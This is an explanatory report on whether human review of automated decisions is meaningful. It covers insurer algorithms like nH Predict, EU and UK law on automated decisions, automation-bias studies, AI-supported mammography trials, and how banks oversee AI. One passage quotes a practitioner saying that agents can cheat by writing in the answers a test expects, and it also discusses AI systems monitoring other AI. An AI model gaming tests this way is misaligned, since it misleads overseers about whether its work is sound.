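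The other dispute concerns UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, and an algorithm called nH Predict. The algorithm estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with about six million earlier patients. Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other families sued in 2023, alleging that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement.

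UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide that helps staff and families plan care, and that the company, not the tool, makes coverage decisions according to Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the families' claims but let them pursue two based on their contracts. The plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the court can examine whether they really did, but it has not yet ruled on that.

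According to Potter, internal documents set a 2023 target for staff who worked with the forecast to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, and those who missed it risked discipline. For a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even if managers applied the target only to a group's average, staff who gave one patient an extra week would have had to cut a week from other patients' stays to meet it. Staff could therefore read every file carefully and still have almost no room to decide.

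### What appeals can and can't show

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from the lawsuit against UnitedHealth. The complaint alleges that about 90% of refusals were reversed when patients appealed, but also that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, if 100,000 patients received refusals, 200 would appeal and 180 would win. We can infer very little from those appeals about how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong.

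Let *a* be the share of refusals that people appeal and *r* the share of appeals that succeed. If appeals always reach the right answer, the share of all refusals that were wrong is between *a* × *r* and 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*).

| | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all refusals that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as the complaint alleges | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% to 99.98% |
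| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | About 12% | More than 80% | About 10% to 98% |

The true figures are probably well inside these ranges. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the refusals that nobody appeals may be sounder on average. But sick, old or poor patients may give up even when an appeal would succeed. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean the reviewer made a mistake, because the doctor may have sent in a missing test result after the refusal.

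High reversal rates show that appeals matter to the people who make them, and that a right to appeal protects few patients when hardly anyone uses it. To find the error rate, an insurer or regulator could have independent clinicians review a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would give the share they considered wrong to within about five percentage points.

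### How courts and regulators define human involvement

In Europe, this question falls under data protection law. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions cover contracts, consent and specific laws, but in most of those cases people can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. European data protection authorities have warned that a firm can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under their guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

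In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan, had argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. But a low score led to a refusal in almost every case, and if the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, neither company would have had to answer for an automated decision.

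This test depends on how the score is used, not on who signs. A court applying it to a tool like nH Predict would ask how often staff departed from the forecast, and a target of 1% would be strong evidence against the insurer.

The UK moved the test into legislation with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Firms may make more of these decisions than before, provided that they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health records. The act doesn't define "meaningful" in detail, though ministers can do so for particular kinds of decision. In its guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, expects reviewers to weigh the system's recommendation against other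 evidence and to have the authority to override it.

A newer EU law, the revised consumer credit directive, applies even when a decision isn't "solely" automated. Since 20 November 2026, it has given borrowers a right to human intervention whenever a credit check *involves* automated processing of their data, so a bank can't avoid the duty by adding a clerk. Borrowers can ask for an explanation, put their side of the case and have the lender review the decision. But they have to ask, and the directive can't guarantee that the reviewer will think independently of the software.

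### Whether reviewers with enough time judge independently

Most of these legal tests assume that a competent person with authority and information will use both, but experiments give reason to doubt it. In the 1990s, researchers in the United States found that people in flight simulators often trusted an automated aid over their own instruments. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges that were always correct, and gave some of them an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid did not flag a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it. But the students were also doing other tasks, so they may have relied on the aid partly because they were busy.

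Radiologists reading scans without that distraction made similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
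|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a great deal, which supports rules requiring expertise in the particular treatment. But when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong.

More recent trials tested whether training or explanations would help. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. One group saw correct advice from a chatbot on six written cases, and the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The doctors had 75 minutes, more than 12 minutes per case, and could ignore the advice.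 Those who saw only correct advice scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw advice with errors scored 73%. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better on their own.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023), an earlier randomised study, tested 457 American clinicians on written cases with and without AI. They diagnosed 73% correctly without AI, and their accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Adding an image that showed which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model didn't significantly reduce this drop. Reviewers can therefore be less accurate with faulty advice than with no advice.

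Reviewers can also approve an unfair recommendation because it suits their employer, as the European Commission's experiment with hiring and lending professionals suggested. Giving reviewers more time would do little to prevent this.

All these experiments included far more errors than a good system would make, so the results don't predict how often an insurer's clinicians will be wrong. They do show that time and authority aren't enough. A better-designed task may help. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting AI advice, including the one Green mentioned, having them make their own choice first. In this study of 199 people, those given these designs relied on wrong advice less than those who simply saw an explanation, but they still followed some of it, and they liked the most effective designs least.

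### Signs of a real decision

A regulator can ask for records that would look different if the clinician were only signing. In a June 2026 letter from Rep. DelBene's office (2026), members of Congress asked CMS for some of these records for WISeR, including decision times, the share of requests refused and appeal rates. Those figures describe the whole process, while the following measures concern the reviewer.

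| Sign | What to measure | What should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | How long the reviewer spent on each file, including the fastest tenth of cases | Less time than anyone needs to read the file, or refusals signed in batches |
| Disagreement rate | How often the reviewer rejects the software's recommendation, by reviewer and type of case | A rate near zero when independent checks find errors |
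| Access to evidence | Whether the reviewer had the original records and opened them | Decisions based only on the software's summary |
| Power to overrule | How often an overruling takes effect, and what happens to the reviewer's pay and workload | Targets that tie staff to the software's output |

A very short review time is more informative than a long one or an average. If a file takes at least two minutes to read, a reviewer who signs after five seconds can't have made an independent decision about what is in it. A long time doesn't prove much, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. An average can mislead because a few long reviews may raise it even when thousands of others were instant.

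The insurer also needs to measure reviewers' accuracy, not just how often they disagree with the software. Suppose the software recommends refusing 1,000 requests, of which 100 deserve approval. A good reviewer approves 80 of those 100 and wrongly approves 2% of the other 900, so they disagree with the software 98 times. A careless reviewer who approved 98 requests at random would have the same disagreement rate but would approve only about ten of the 100 that deserved it. The insurer can tell the two reviewers apart by mixing in requests whose correct outcome a panel of independent clinicians has already agreed on, including some where the software's recommendation is wrong. A bank can do the same with its alerts.

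A reviewer's power to overrule is the hardest to judge from records, because reviewers who expect trouble for using it may never try. Regulators can examine bonus schemes, staff targets and disciplinary files, and interview people who have left. In WISeR they would also have to look at how the company makes money, because a clinician on a fixed salary may have no personal reason to refuse a request but still works for a company whose revenue depends on refusals.

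## Can a machine safely replace a human check? Breast cancer screening

An insurer may never learn that it wrongly refused a treatment, but a breast cancer that radiologists miss is often found within a couple of years. Screening programmes can therefore measure what happens when a machine takes over part of the human check, and Swedish researchers have done so in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women.

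### Why two radiologists read each mammogram

In most European programmes, two radiologists independently read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. If they disagree, they discuss the case or a third radiologist decides. The evidence review for the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) estimated that two readers find 37 more cancers than one for every 100,000 mammograms. They also reduce interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal result and before the next scheduled screening, from 220 to 172. But 443 more healthy women have a false alarm.

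A programme therefore needs about 2,700 extra readings to find one more cancer. Much of this evidence dates from the era of X-ray film. The reviewers also noted that a second reader helps less when both readers are highly experienced.

Health policies put pressure on these programmes to use AI by adding patients when radiologists are already scarce, though no regulator orders them to use it. Germany has invited women over 70 to screening since January 2025, and since March 2026 its radiation rules have also allowed screening from age 45, according to the G-BA's *Tragende Gründe zum Beschluss des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über die Einleitung des Bewertungsverfahrens* (2026). The G-BA, which decides what German public health insurance covers, is now considering whether to pay for the younger group. That would add about 600,000 women a year, according to the *Stellungnahme* (2025), a submission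 from the DVTA, which represents the technologists who take the X-rays.

Having two readers check each of these women's mammograms would require 1.2 million more readings. The current edition of the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggests that each reader read 3,500 to 11,000 mammograms a year, so Germany would need the equivalent of about 110 to 340 more readers.

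### The MASAI trial

In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score.

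The final results, which covered interval cancers, appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). The detection rates below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
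| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Healthy women with a false alarm | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. A programme that needed 200,000 readings for 100,000 women would need about 112,000.

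MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is no more than a set amount worse than the old one. The researchers decided beforehand to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Screening with AI met the limit because the top of that range is below 1.20.

The result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so it doesn't show that AI reduces them. There were 82 with AI and 93 without, a difference that chance could easily produce, though Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline.

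The 20% margin looks reasonable given the older evidence. In the film studies, interval cancers were about 28% more common with one reader than with two. If the Swedish software had saved work without replacing any of the second reader's benefit, it would probably have failed to meet the margin. Still, a programme that adopts the method has to accept a possible 18% increase, or about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

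Interval cancers are the decisive measure because a method can raise its detection rate by finding tumours that would never have harmed anyone. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* reports that they are also more aggressive and more often fatal than cancers found at screening. They include cancers that neither the software nor the radiologists noticed, which comparing the two could not reveal. Some are new tumours that nobody could have seen earlier, so even perfect reading wouldn't eliminate interval cancers.

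Sensitivity is less informative, because it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, harmful or not. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2, so many of the additional cancers probably wouldn't have caused symptoms within two years. Radiologists might have caught some of them at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. The expert panel takes the more hopeful view, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes.

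MASAI is also a single trial in one country with one AI system, as *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the research, points out. The trial supports dropping the second human reading for most women, but it didn't test dropping both, because a radiologist still read every mammogram.

### What PRAIM can and can't show

Germany's PRAIM study observed AI in routine use. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists could choose whether to use software from Vara, a Berlin company. Vara funded the study, according to MedTech Dive.

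Two radiologists still read each mammogram. The software tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. If a radiologist saw nothing wrong with a scan that the software had rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Because the alert came only after the radiologist's own reading, it limited automation bias, which had misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

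With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. But they chose when to use the software, and many could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged scans with Vara's software and then switched to another program for harder scans, partly because it had better tools for comparing images. As a result, 47% of scans in the group without AI lacked the tag, compared with 41% in the AI group, and scans without the tag are much more likely to show cancer.

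Eisemann and colleagues discovered this during the study and corrected for it in their analysis. The uncorrected rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so about half of the estimated advantage comes from the correction. Their method held up under thorough testing, but no correction can rule out that radiologists also chose for reasons nobody recorded. MASAI avoided this problem by assigning women at random.

PRAIM also has no interval-cancer results yet. The clearest increase was in detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. This is an early form of cancer that is confined to the milk ducts and may never spread. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be chance. The study shows that the software can work with many radiologists and five makes of X-ray equipment, but not whether it prevents dangerous cancers from being missed.

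### When no radiologist looks

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, the number of readings would have fallen by 57% and detection would still have been about 17% higher than without AI. Radiologists using AI found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans tagged as normal, or one in about 7,700. They typically spent 16 seconds on such a scan, compared with 30 seconds on an untagged one.

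This was a calculation, though, and the 20 cancers are only the ones that radiologists noticed. A study in Spain tested the idea in 31,301 women, with software clearing the low-risk scans and two radiologists reading the rest with AI support. The workload fell by 64%, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Recalls also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5% of women. Detection rates don't include cancers in scans that the software wrongly cleared, so interval cancers matter more here than in MASAI.

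In September 2026 Vara received the first European certificate for software that reports a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the PRAIM study, the company's main evidence, tested AI-supported double reading instead. The certificate lets Vara sell its software for this use, but national programmes decide whether to adopt it.

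Vara describes a monitoring system that tracks equipment, cancer detection and recall rates at each site, and returns the site to full human reading if these move outside set limits. This is a sensible safeguard, but small drops in cancer detection would be hard to spot. A typical PRAIM site screened about 2,000 women a month and would find about 13 cancers. That number varies so much by chance that a loss of one or two a month could go unnoticed for a long time.

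The second weakness is that human reading has to remain available. If a programme used the software to halve its staff, it couldn't suddenly go back to having people read every scan. If it kept all its staff, a radiologist who used to read 6,000 mammograms a year would read about 2,600, below the minimum that the European guidelines suggest. Programmes could face the same problem as airlines, which rely on pilots to take over but give them little practice.

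Most official bodies have been more cautious than the certificate allows.

- **European guidelines.** They suggest two human readers with AI support, and suggest not using a single reader with AI. The panel decided on its AI recommendations in July 2023, according to the European Commission, long before MASAI's interval-cancer results.
- **Italy.** Guidelines from ten scientific societies let AI choose which scans get one human reading and which get two, but advise against replacing the second reader with AI, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening*. They aren't binding.
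- **Germany.** Two independent doctors are still compulsory in the screening programme, but the 2025 national guideline wants to try AI as a substitute for double reading soon, according to DocCheck.
- **Sweden.** Many regions have begun using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.
- **United Kingdom.** A trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing AI as the second reader, according to Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*.

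### Who answers for a missed cancer

A certificate doesn't settle who is liable when software misses a cancer. If a radiologist read the scan, a patient can argue that a competent reader would have seen the tumour. If nobody read it, the patient would have to bring a claim against the programme that chose the software or the company that made it. For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the EU's revised product liability directive makes claims against the company somewhat easier. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of negligence. But one missed cancer doesn't prove the software was defective, since radiologists miss cancers too.

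Working with AI may leave a radiologist more exposed to blame. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw. Rejecting an alert is often reasonable, because even the alerts they accepted led to a cancer diagnosis only about a fifth of the time. But if the woman later turns out to have cancer, there is a record that a named doctor dismissed the machine's warning. Radiologists who fear this might accept every alert, and more healthy women would then be recalled. Programmes could reduce the fear by deciding in advance how they will judge such cases.

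### Do people and AI do better together?

Research on other tasks is less encouraging. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses occurred mainly in decision-making tasks, while tasks such as writing showed more promise.

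It also mattered whether people or the AI did better alone. People classifying photographs of birds got 81% right alone, the AI got 73%, and together they got 90%. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 55% right alone, the AI got 73%, and together they got 69%. People who are good at a task can probably tell when the machine is wrong, while those who are worse than the machine tend to overrule it in the wrong cases.

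Those experiments mostly used older AI, but later trials also failed to show that doctors using GPT-4 did better than GPT-4 alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) found that 50 doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In Goh and colleagues' 2025 trial on treatment decisions, GPT-4 helped doctors, but doctors with GPT-4 did only about as well as GPT-4 alone.

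In almost all of the 106 experiments, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. Only three split the task in advance. Screening programmes divide the work differently. In MASAI, the software determined how many people would read each scan. In PRAIM, its alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and radiologists found the 20 cancers in scans it had tagged as normal, so each caught cancers the other had missed. This supports giving people and machines separate roles, as those who favour redesign recommend. But neither study had a group in which AI read every scan alone, so neither can show that radiologists and AI together do better than AI alone.

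### A legal limit on slides per day

If people keep reading screening tests, a regulator can protect the quality of their work by limiting how many they read. The United States does this for cervical screening, in which laboratory staff look for abnormal cells under a microscope. In 1987 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some laboratories paid screeners by the slide and rushed them so much that they missed cancers. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988.

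Under the resulting regulations, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, even if they work for several laboratories. That allows 4.8 minutes per slide over an eight-hour day. The limit is proportionally lower for anyone who works fewer hours. Laboratories may not treat 100 as a target. A supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener based on their accuracy and reassess it at least every six months. Laboratories must also recheck at least 10% of the slides that screeners judged normal.

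Regulators later had to adapt the limit to machines that pick out the parts of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells. A screener looks at those parts and examines the whole slide only if something seems wrong. In 2010 the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical devices, clarified how to count this work toward the limit.

| What the screener examines | Counts as |
|---|---|
| Only the parts the machine selected | 0.5 slides |
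| The whole slide, without the machine's selection | 1 slide |
| The selected parts, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides |

If a screener has to examine the whole slide in 20% of cases, each case counts as 0.7 slides on average, and the daily limit is 142 cases. The machine raises output by about 42%, and the laboratory has to hire more people to increase it further. A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology later recommended a laboratory average of no more than 70 slides a day for machine-assisted screening, so the legal limit may be too high.

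A limit on workload stops an employer from cutting the time per case whenever the software improves, though it can't make anyone pay attention. A similar rule for insurers would have made it illegal for Cigna to refuse claims in 1.2 seconds each.

### What made substitution possible

The software in MASAI had a narrow task. It scored similar images for signs of one disease and didn't diagnose anyone or choose a treatment. When it raised a false alarm, further tests could correct the mistake. An algorithm like nH Predict has a much broader task, and a wrong prediction can change the outcome by ending a patient's care.

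Researchers could also find out which normal results were wrong, because they followed the women for two years whether or not anyone had complained. An insurer can have independent clinicians review a random sample of refusals, but their opinions are weaker evidence than a diagnosis.

Finally, the researchers set the limit for acceptable harm before they saw the results, and compared the new method with the one that programmes already used. Green would require this kind of evidence from a government agency. The trial had to be large because interval cancers are rare. Even with more than 100,000 women, the result only just fell within the limit, and a trial that had to rule out a 10% increase would need far more women.

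The evidence also goes out of date. The last women in MASAI had their mammograms in 2022, and the interval-cancer results appeared in 2026. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM. A programme that adopts AI today will probably use a version that no trial has tested, on equipment and patients that differ from those in Sweden. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that accuracy varies widely between settings and recommends that each programme test the software locally and keep monitoring it. A programme could monitor it by still having two people read a random sample of low-risk scans, which would also keep some radiologists in practice.

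## How firms meet both demands in practice

Few firms can run a trial with 100,000 people before they let software take over part of a human check. Most have to divide the work between software and staff with much less evidence, while customers want fast answers and staff have time to review only some cases. Firms have responded in seven main ways: sorting cases by risk, reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards, approving the rule instead of each case, hiring or outsourcing reviewers, using software to monitor other software, delaying deployment, and approving cases in bulk.

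### Reviewing only some cases

Sorting cases by risk saves staff time because they see only the cases that seem to need them. The Financial Stability Board describes a large regional bank whose software looks for small businesses starting to run short of cash. Staff then contact those borrowers and may offer to restructure their loans. In 2022 the software flagged over 95% of the loans that later went bad, at least three months before the borrowers struggled to pay. The bank says more than 80% of the at-risk borrowers it identified avoided default.

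The board doesn't report how many healthy businesses the software flagged. A bank that flagged every borrower would catch 100% of the bad loans, and most of the borrowers it contacted would avoid default without any help. To judge the software's sorting from these results, a supervisor would also need to know the number of false alarms and what happened to similar borrowers whom nobody contacted.

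The board's final guidance, published in October 2026, also supports sorting cases by risk. It calls for more intensive human oversight where the risk is higher, according to The Express Tribune. But a serious case given a low risk score may never reach a person.

Firms can look for such cases by sampling. At the Hong Kong bank, staff check some of the alerts that the model has closed. The Financial Stability Board suggests similar spot checks on text from generative AI, to confirm that its quality does not decline over time.

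Where in the process people take the sample also matters. Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority, told Insurance Journal that people should check AI's work at numerous points in a long chain, not only at the end. Suppose software reads a loan applicant's payslip, works out what they can afford and drafts a decision. If it mistakes a monthly salary for a weekly one, the draft will look reasonable to anyone who sees only the recorded income. Someone who compared a few payslips with the recorded incomes would notice the mistake.

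### Approving the rule: card fraud

A bank can also have people approve the rules its software applies, and let the software handle individual payments. The Financial Stability Board (FSB)'s main example is a large bank where an AI agent looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules to stop them. The bank's fraud analysts review every rule before it takes effect. The FSB doesn't name the bank, but the details match what Commonwealth Bank of Australia said when it announced its agent in April 2026.

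According to CommBank (2026), its fraud systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day, including payments and customers' activity in its app. A software agent, which the bank's engineers built in three months, assesses how serious a suspicious pattern is and drafts a rule to intercept it. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% between the first halves of the 2025 and 2026 financial years.

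The board calls this human-in-the-loop oversight, which is accurate for the rules. Oversight of the payments is closer to human-in-command, because people set the limits and software applies them. This is the only practical arrangement at this scale, since the bank handles more than 20 million payments a day and reviewing each for a minute would take about 47,600 people. If the agent proposed ten rules a day and each took two hours to review, three analysts could review them all.

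Analysts can also test a rule, which they can't do with a decision on a single payment. They can run the rule on last month's payments and count how many frauds it would have stopped and how many genuine payments it would have blocked. This works less well for the new types of fraud that the agent is meant to find, because there are few past examples of them.

A mistake in a rule does far more damage than a mistake about one payment. If a rule covered all the bank's payments and wrongly stopped one in 10,000, it would block 2,000 genuine payments a day. An analyst might accept that for a rule that stops a lot of fraud, but 100 such rules could together block up to 200,000 genuine payments a day. So someone has to review the rules' combined effect as well as each new rule.

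The published figures reveal very little about how well the analysts do their job.

- **The share of rules.** "Three quarters" includes every rule that the agent helped to develop or update, so its part may range from changing one threshold to writing the whole rule. The bank doesn't say how many proposals its analysts rejected or changed, or how long they spent on each. They may have stopped dozens of bad rules or approved everything.
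- **The fall in losses.** The board says the agent helped to reduce losses. The bank is more careful and gives credit to its fraud technology as a whole. CommBank (2026) had already reported the same fall in February, two months before it announced the agent, and attributed it to AI methods in general. The bank hasn't published the agent's launch date, so the agent may have run for only part of the period.
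- **The earlier trend.** Losses to scams, a different measure, had already fallen 76% from their peak by the second half of the 2025 financial year, according to CommBank (2025).
- **Blocked customers.** Neither the board nor the bank reports how many genuine payments the new rules stopped.

Even if the agent had caused the whole fall, this wouldn't show that human approval helped, because the rules might have worked just as well without it. The bank could find out by letting rejected rules flag payments without stopping them. If analysts rejected 20 rules in a month and 15 would have blocked mostly genuine payments, the review would clearly be worth doing.

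### Adding reviewers, human or automated

When cases outnumber reviewers, organisations can hire more or outsource the work. TD Bank nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff once regulators were investigating it, and Medicare has outsourced reviews to technology companies in its WISeR pilot. But many banks plan to employ fewer people in the departments that would do this work. Standard Chartered intends to cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030, and HSBC is considering about 20,000 job cuts on the assumption that AI will let it shrink its middle and back offices, according to Insurance Journal. The European Banking Federation expects less drastic changes, because labour shortages and strong unions may lead banks to retrain staff instead.

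New reviewers also need enough experience to recognise a mistake. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners who build or use such systems, in fields from banking to defence. One, from a financial analytics firm, said AI makes senior engineers much more productive but makes junior ones less effective because they can't tell whether its output is sound. An engineering lead at a retail bank worried that employees who leave their core thinking to AI lose the ability to criticise it. If they are right, a firm that replaces experienced staff with cheaper reviewers could keep the same number of checks but catch fewer errors.

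Other firms use software to check software. A practitioner at an educational technology company told Bosch and colleagues that the company has one language model check another's output. The Singaporean bank DBS has begun building a central system to control the AI agents that help it prepare credit memos and serve customers, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. Some securities regulators are experimenting with the same idea, which their international organisation, IOSCO, calls "AI as a judge".

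Using one AI system to check another works better when the two make different mistakes. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs with 200 errors, and a second model catches 90% of the errors it can recognise. If it can recognise all of them, 20 remain. But if neither model can recognise half of the errors, the checker misses those 100 and a tenth of the others, which leaves 110. A telecoms architect in the interviews therefore wanted one AI system to write the code and another to write the safeguards around it. Otherwise, the architect said, "you test what you implemented and not what you should". Another practitioner warned that agents can cheat by writing in the answers that a test expects, so the checker has to look at how the agent got its result.

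### Delaying deployment

A firm that can't supervise a system properly can postpone using it. The Financial Stability Board describes a large bank that developed a machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to outperform the bank's existing model. In tests, it didn't consistently do so, and its training data didn't represent the data it would process in use. The new model was also more complex, which made it harder to assess. The bank postponed deployment and kept using the old model. Oversight is easiest at this stage, because no customer or trader depends on the new system yet.

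According to The Asian Banker, JPMorgan planned to introduce agents in 2026 that could work for hours without a person, but its chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, said that agents that run for longer weren't ready for corporate use because of security concerns.

A shortage of people who know how to approve a system can also cause delay. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables, one each for smaller and UK-focused banks, the largest international banks, and insurers, to find out what was holding firms back from adopting AI. Participants said that risk teams, who check the business independently, were treating AI cautiously and that this could delay projects. The possible reasons they gave were that too few people had the necessary skills and that firms wanted to be able to prove to supervisors that they had complied.

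Participants disagreed about whether this much caution was right. Several said their usual way of validating models, which relies on understanding how inputs lead to outputs, wouldn't be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread. They wanted to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. They also thought agents made it harder to keep a human in the loop.

These views come from firms that would benefit from easier approval, and the Bank didn't report how many held them or how long projects were delayed. Still, the participants generally supported its existing rules, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. They complained mainly about the work needed to show compliance. If a validation team can assess 20 models a year and the business proposes 60, the team has to delay most of them, assess each one less thoroughly or change its method. Testing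 the whole system might save time, but it could miss a fault like the one in the classifier that recognised snow instead of wolves, unless the tests included unusual cases.

Delay is also risky because staff who can't get an approved tool may use an unapproved one, which the Financial Stability Board calls "shadow AI". The firm then has neither reviewed the tool nor recorded what it did.

### Approving in bulk

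The cheapest way for a firm to meet both demands is to keep the human approval step but spend almost no time on it. Cigna's doctors, for example, allegedly spent 1.2 seconds on each claim. Firms rarely describe their own reviews this way, so journalists, courts or regulators are usually the ones who reveal the practice.

Some success stories don't make clear how long human review takes. The Financial Stability Board reports that a large insurer receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary view on whether it would cover a client. Staff used to take one to three days. AI now drafts the assessment for underwriters to review, and the turnaround is about 45 seconds. If that includes the review, the underwriters can hardly be reading the client's information. If it covers only the draft, the insurer hasn't said how long clients wait or how much work the AI has saved.

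A medium-sized bank described in the same publication uses AI to prepare credit proposals for small businesses in 15 minutes instead of more than a day. In tests, the system matched human reviewers at spotting inconsistent data and possible fraud. But its accuracy at extracting financial data was only "over 80%". If that means up to one figure in five is wrong, a proposal with 20 figures could contain four mistakes, and an approver would have to check all 20 against the original documents. This checking might take up much of the time saved.

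### How the responses compare

| Response | Main cost | Errors it catches | How it fails | What a supervisor could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by risk | Building and testing the scoring model | Mistakes in cases that look risky | A serious case gets a low score and nobody sees it | A random sample of low-scoring cases |
| Sampling afterwards | Some staff time, plus any harm done before the check | Errors that repeat | Rare errors escape, and some corrections come too late | Sample sizes, errors found and what the firm changed |
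| Approving the rule | Time from skilled analysts | Faulty logic, before it affects anyone | One bad approval affects every case, or rules do harm in combination | Rejected rules, test results and review times |
| Hiring or outsourcing | Pay or fees that rise with volume | Errors visible in a single file | Reviewers lack experience or have a reason to agree | Workloads, qualifications, contracts and targets |
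| Software watching software | A second system and its upkeep | Errors that the two systems don't share | Both have the same blind spot | How many planted errors the checker finds |
| Delaying deployment | Lost benefits | Faults that show up in tests | The delay never ends, or staff turn to unapproved tools | Test results and the conditions for launch |
| Approving in bulk | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | The signature hides the lack of review | Time per case and approval rates |

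A firm can move from one row to another without deciding to. If it hires enough reviewers for this year's cases and the volume doubles next year, the same people will be approving in bulk unless somebody changes the process. Sorting, rule approval and automated checks hold up better as volume grows, but all three depend on a few skilled people whose mistakes affect thousands of cases.

### What supervisors have started to ask

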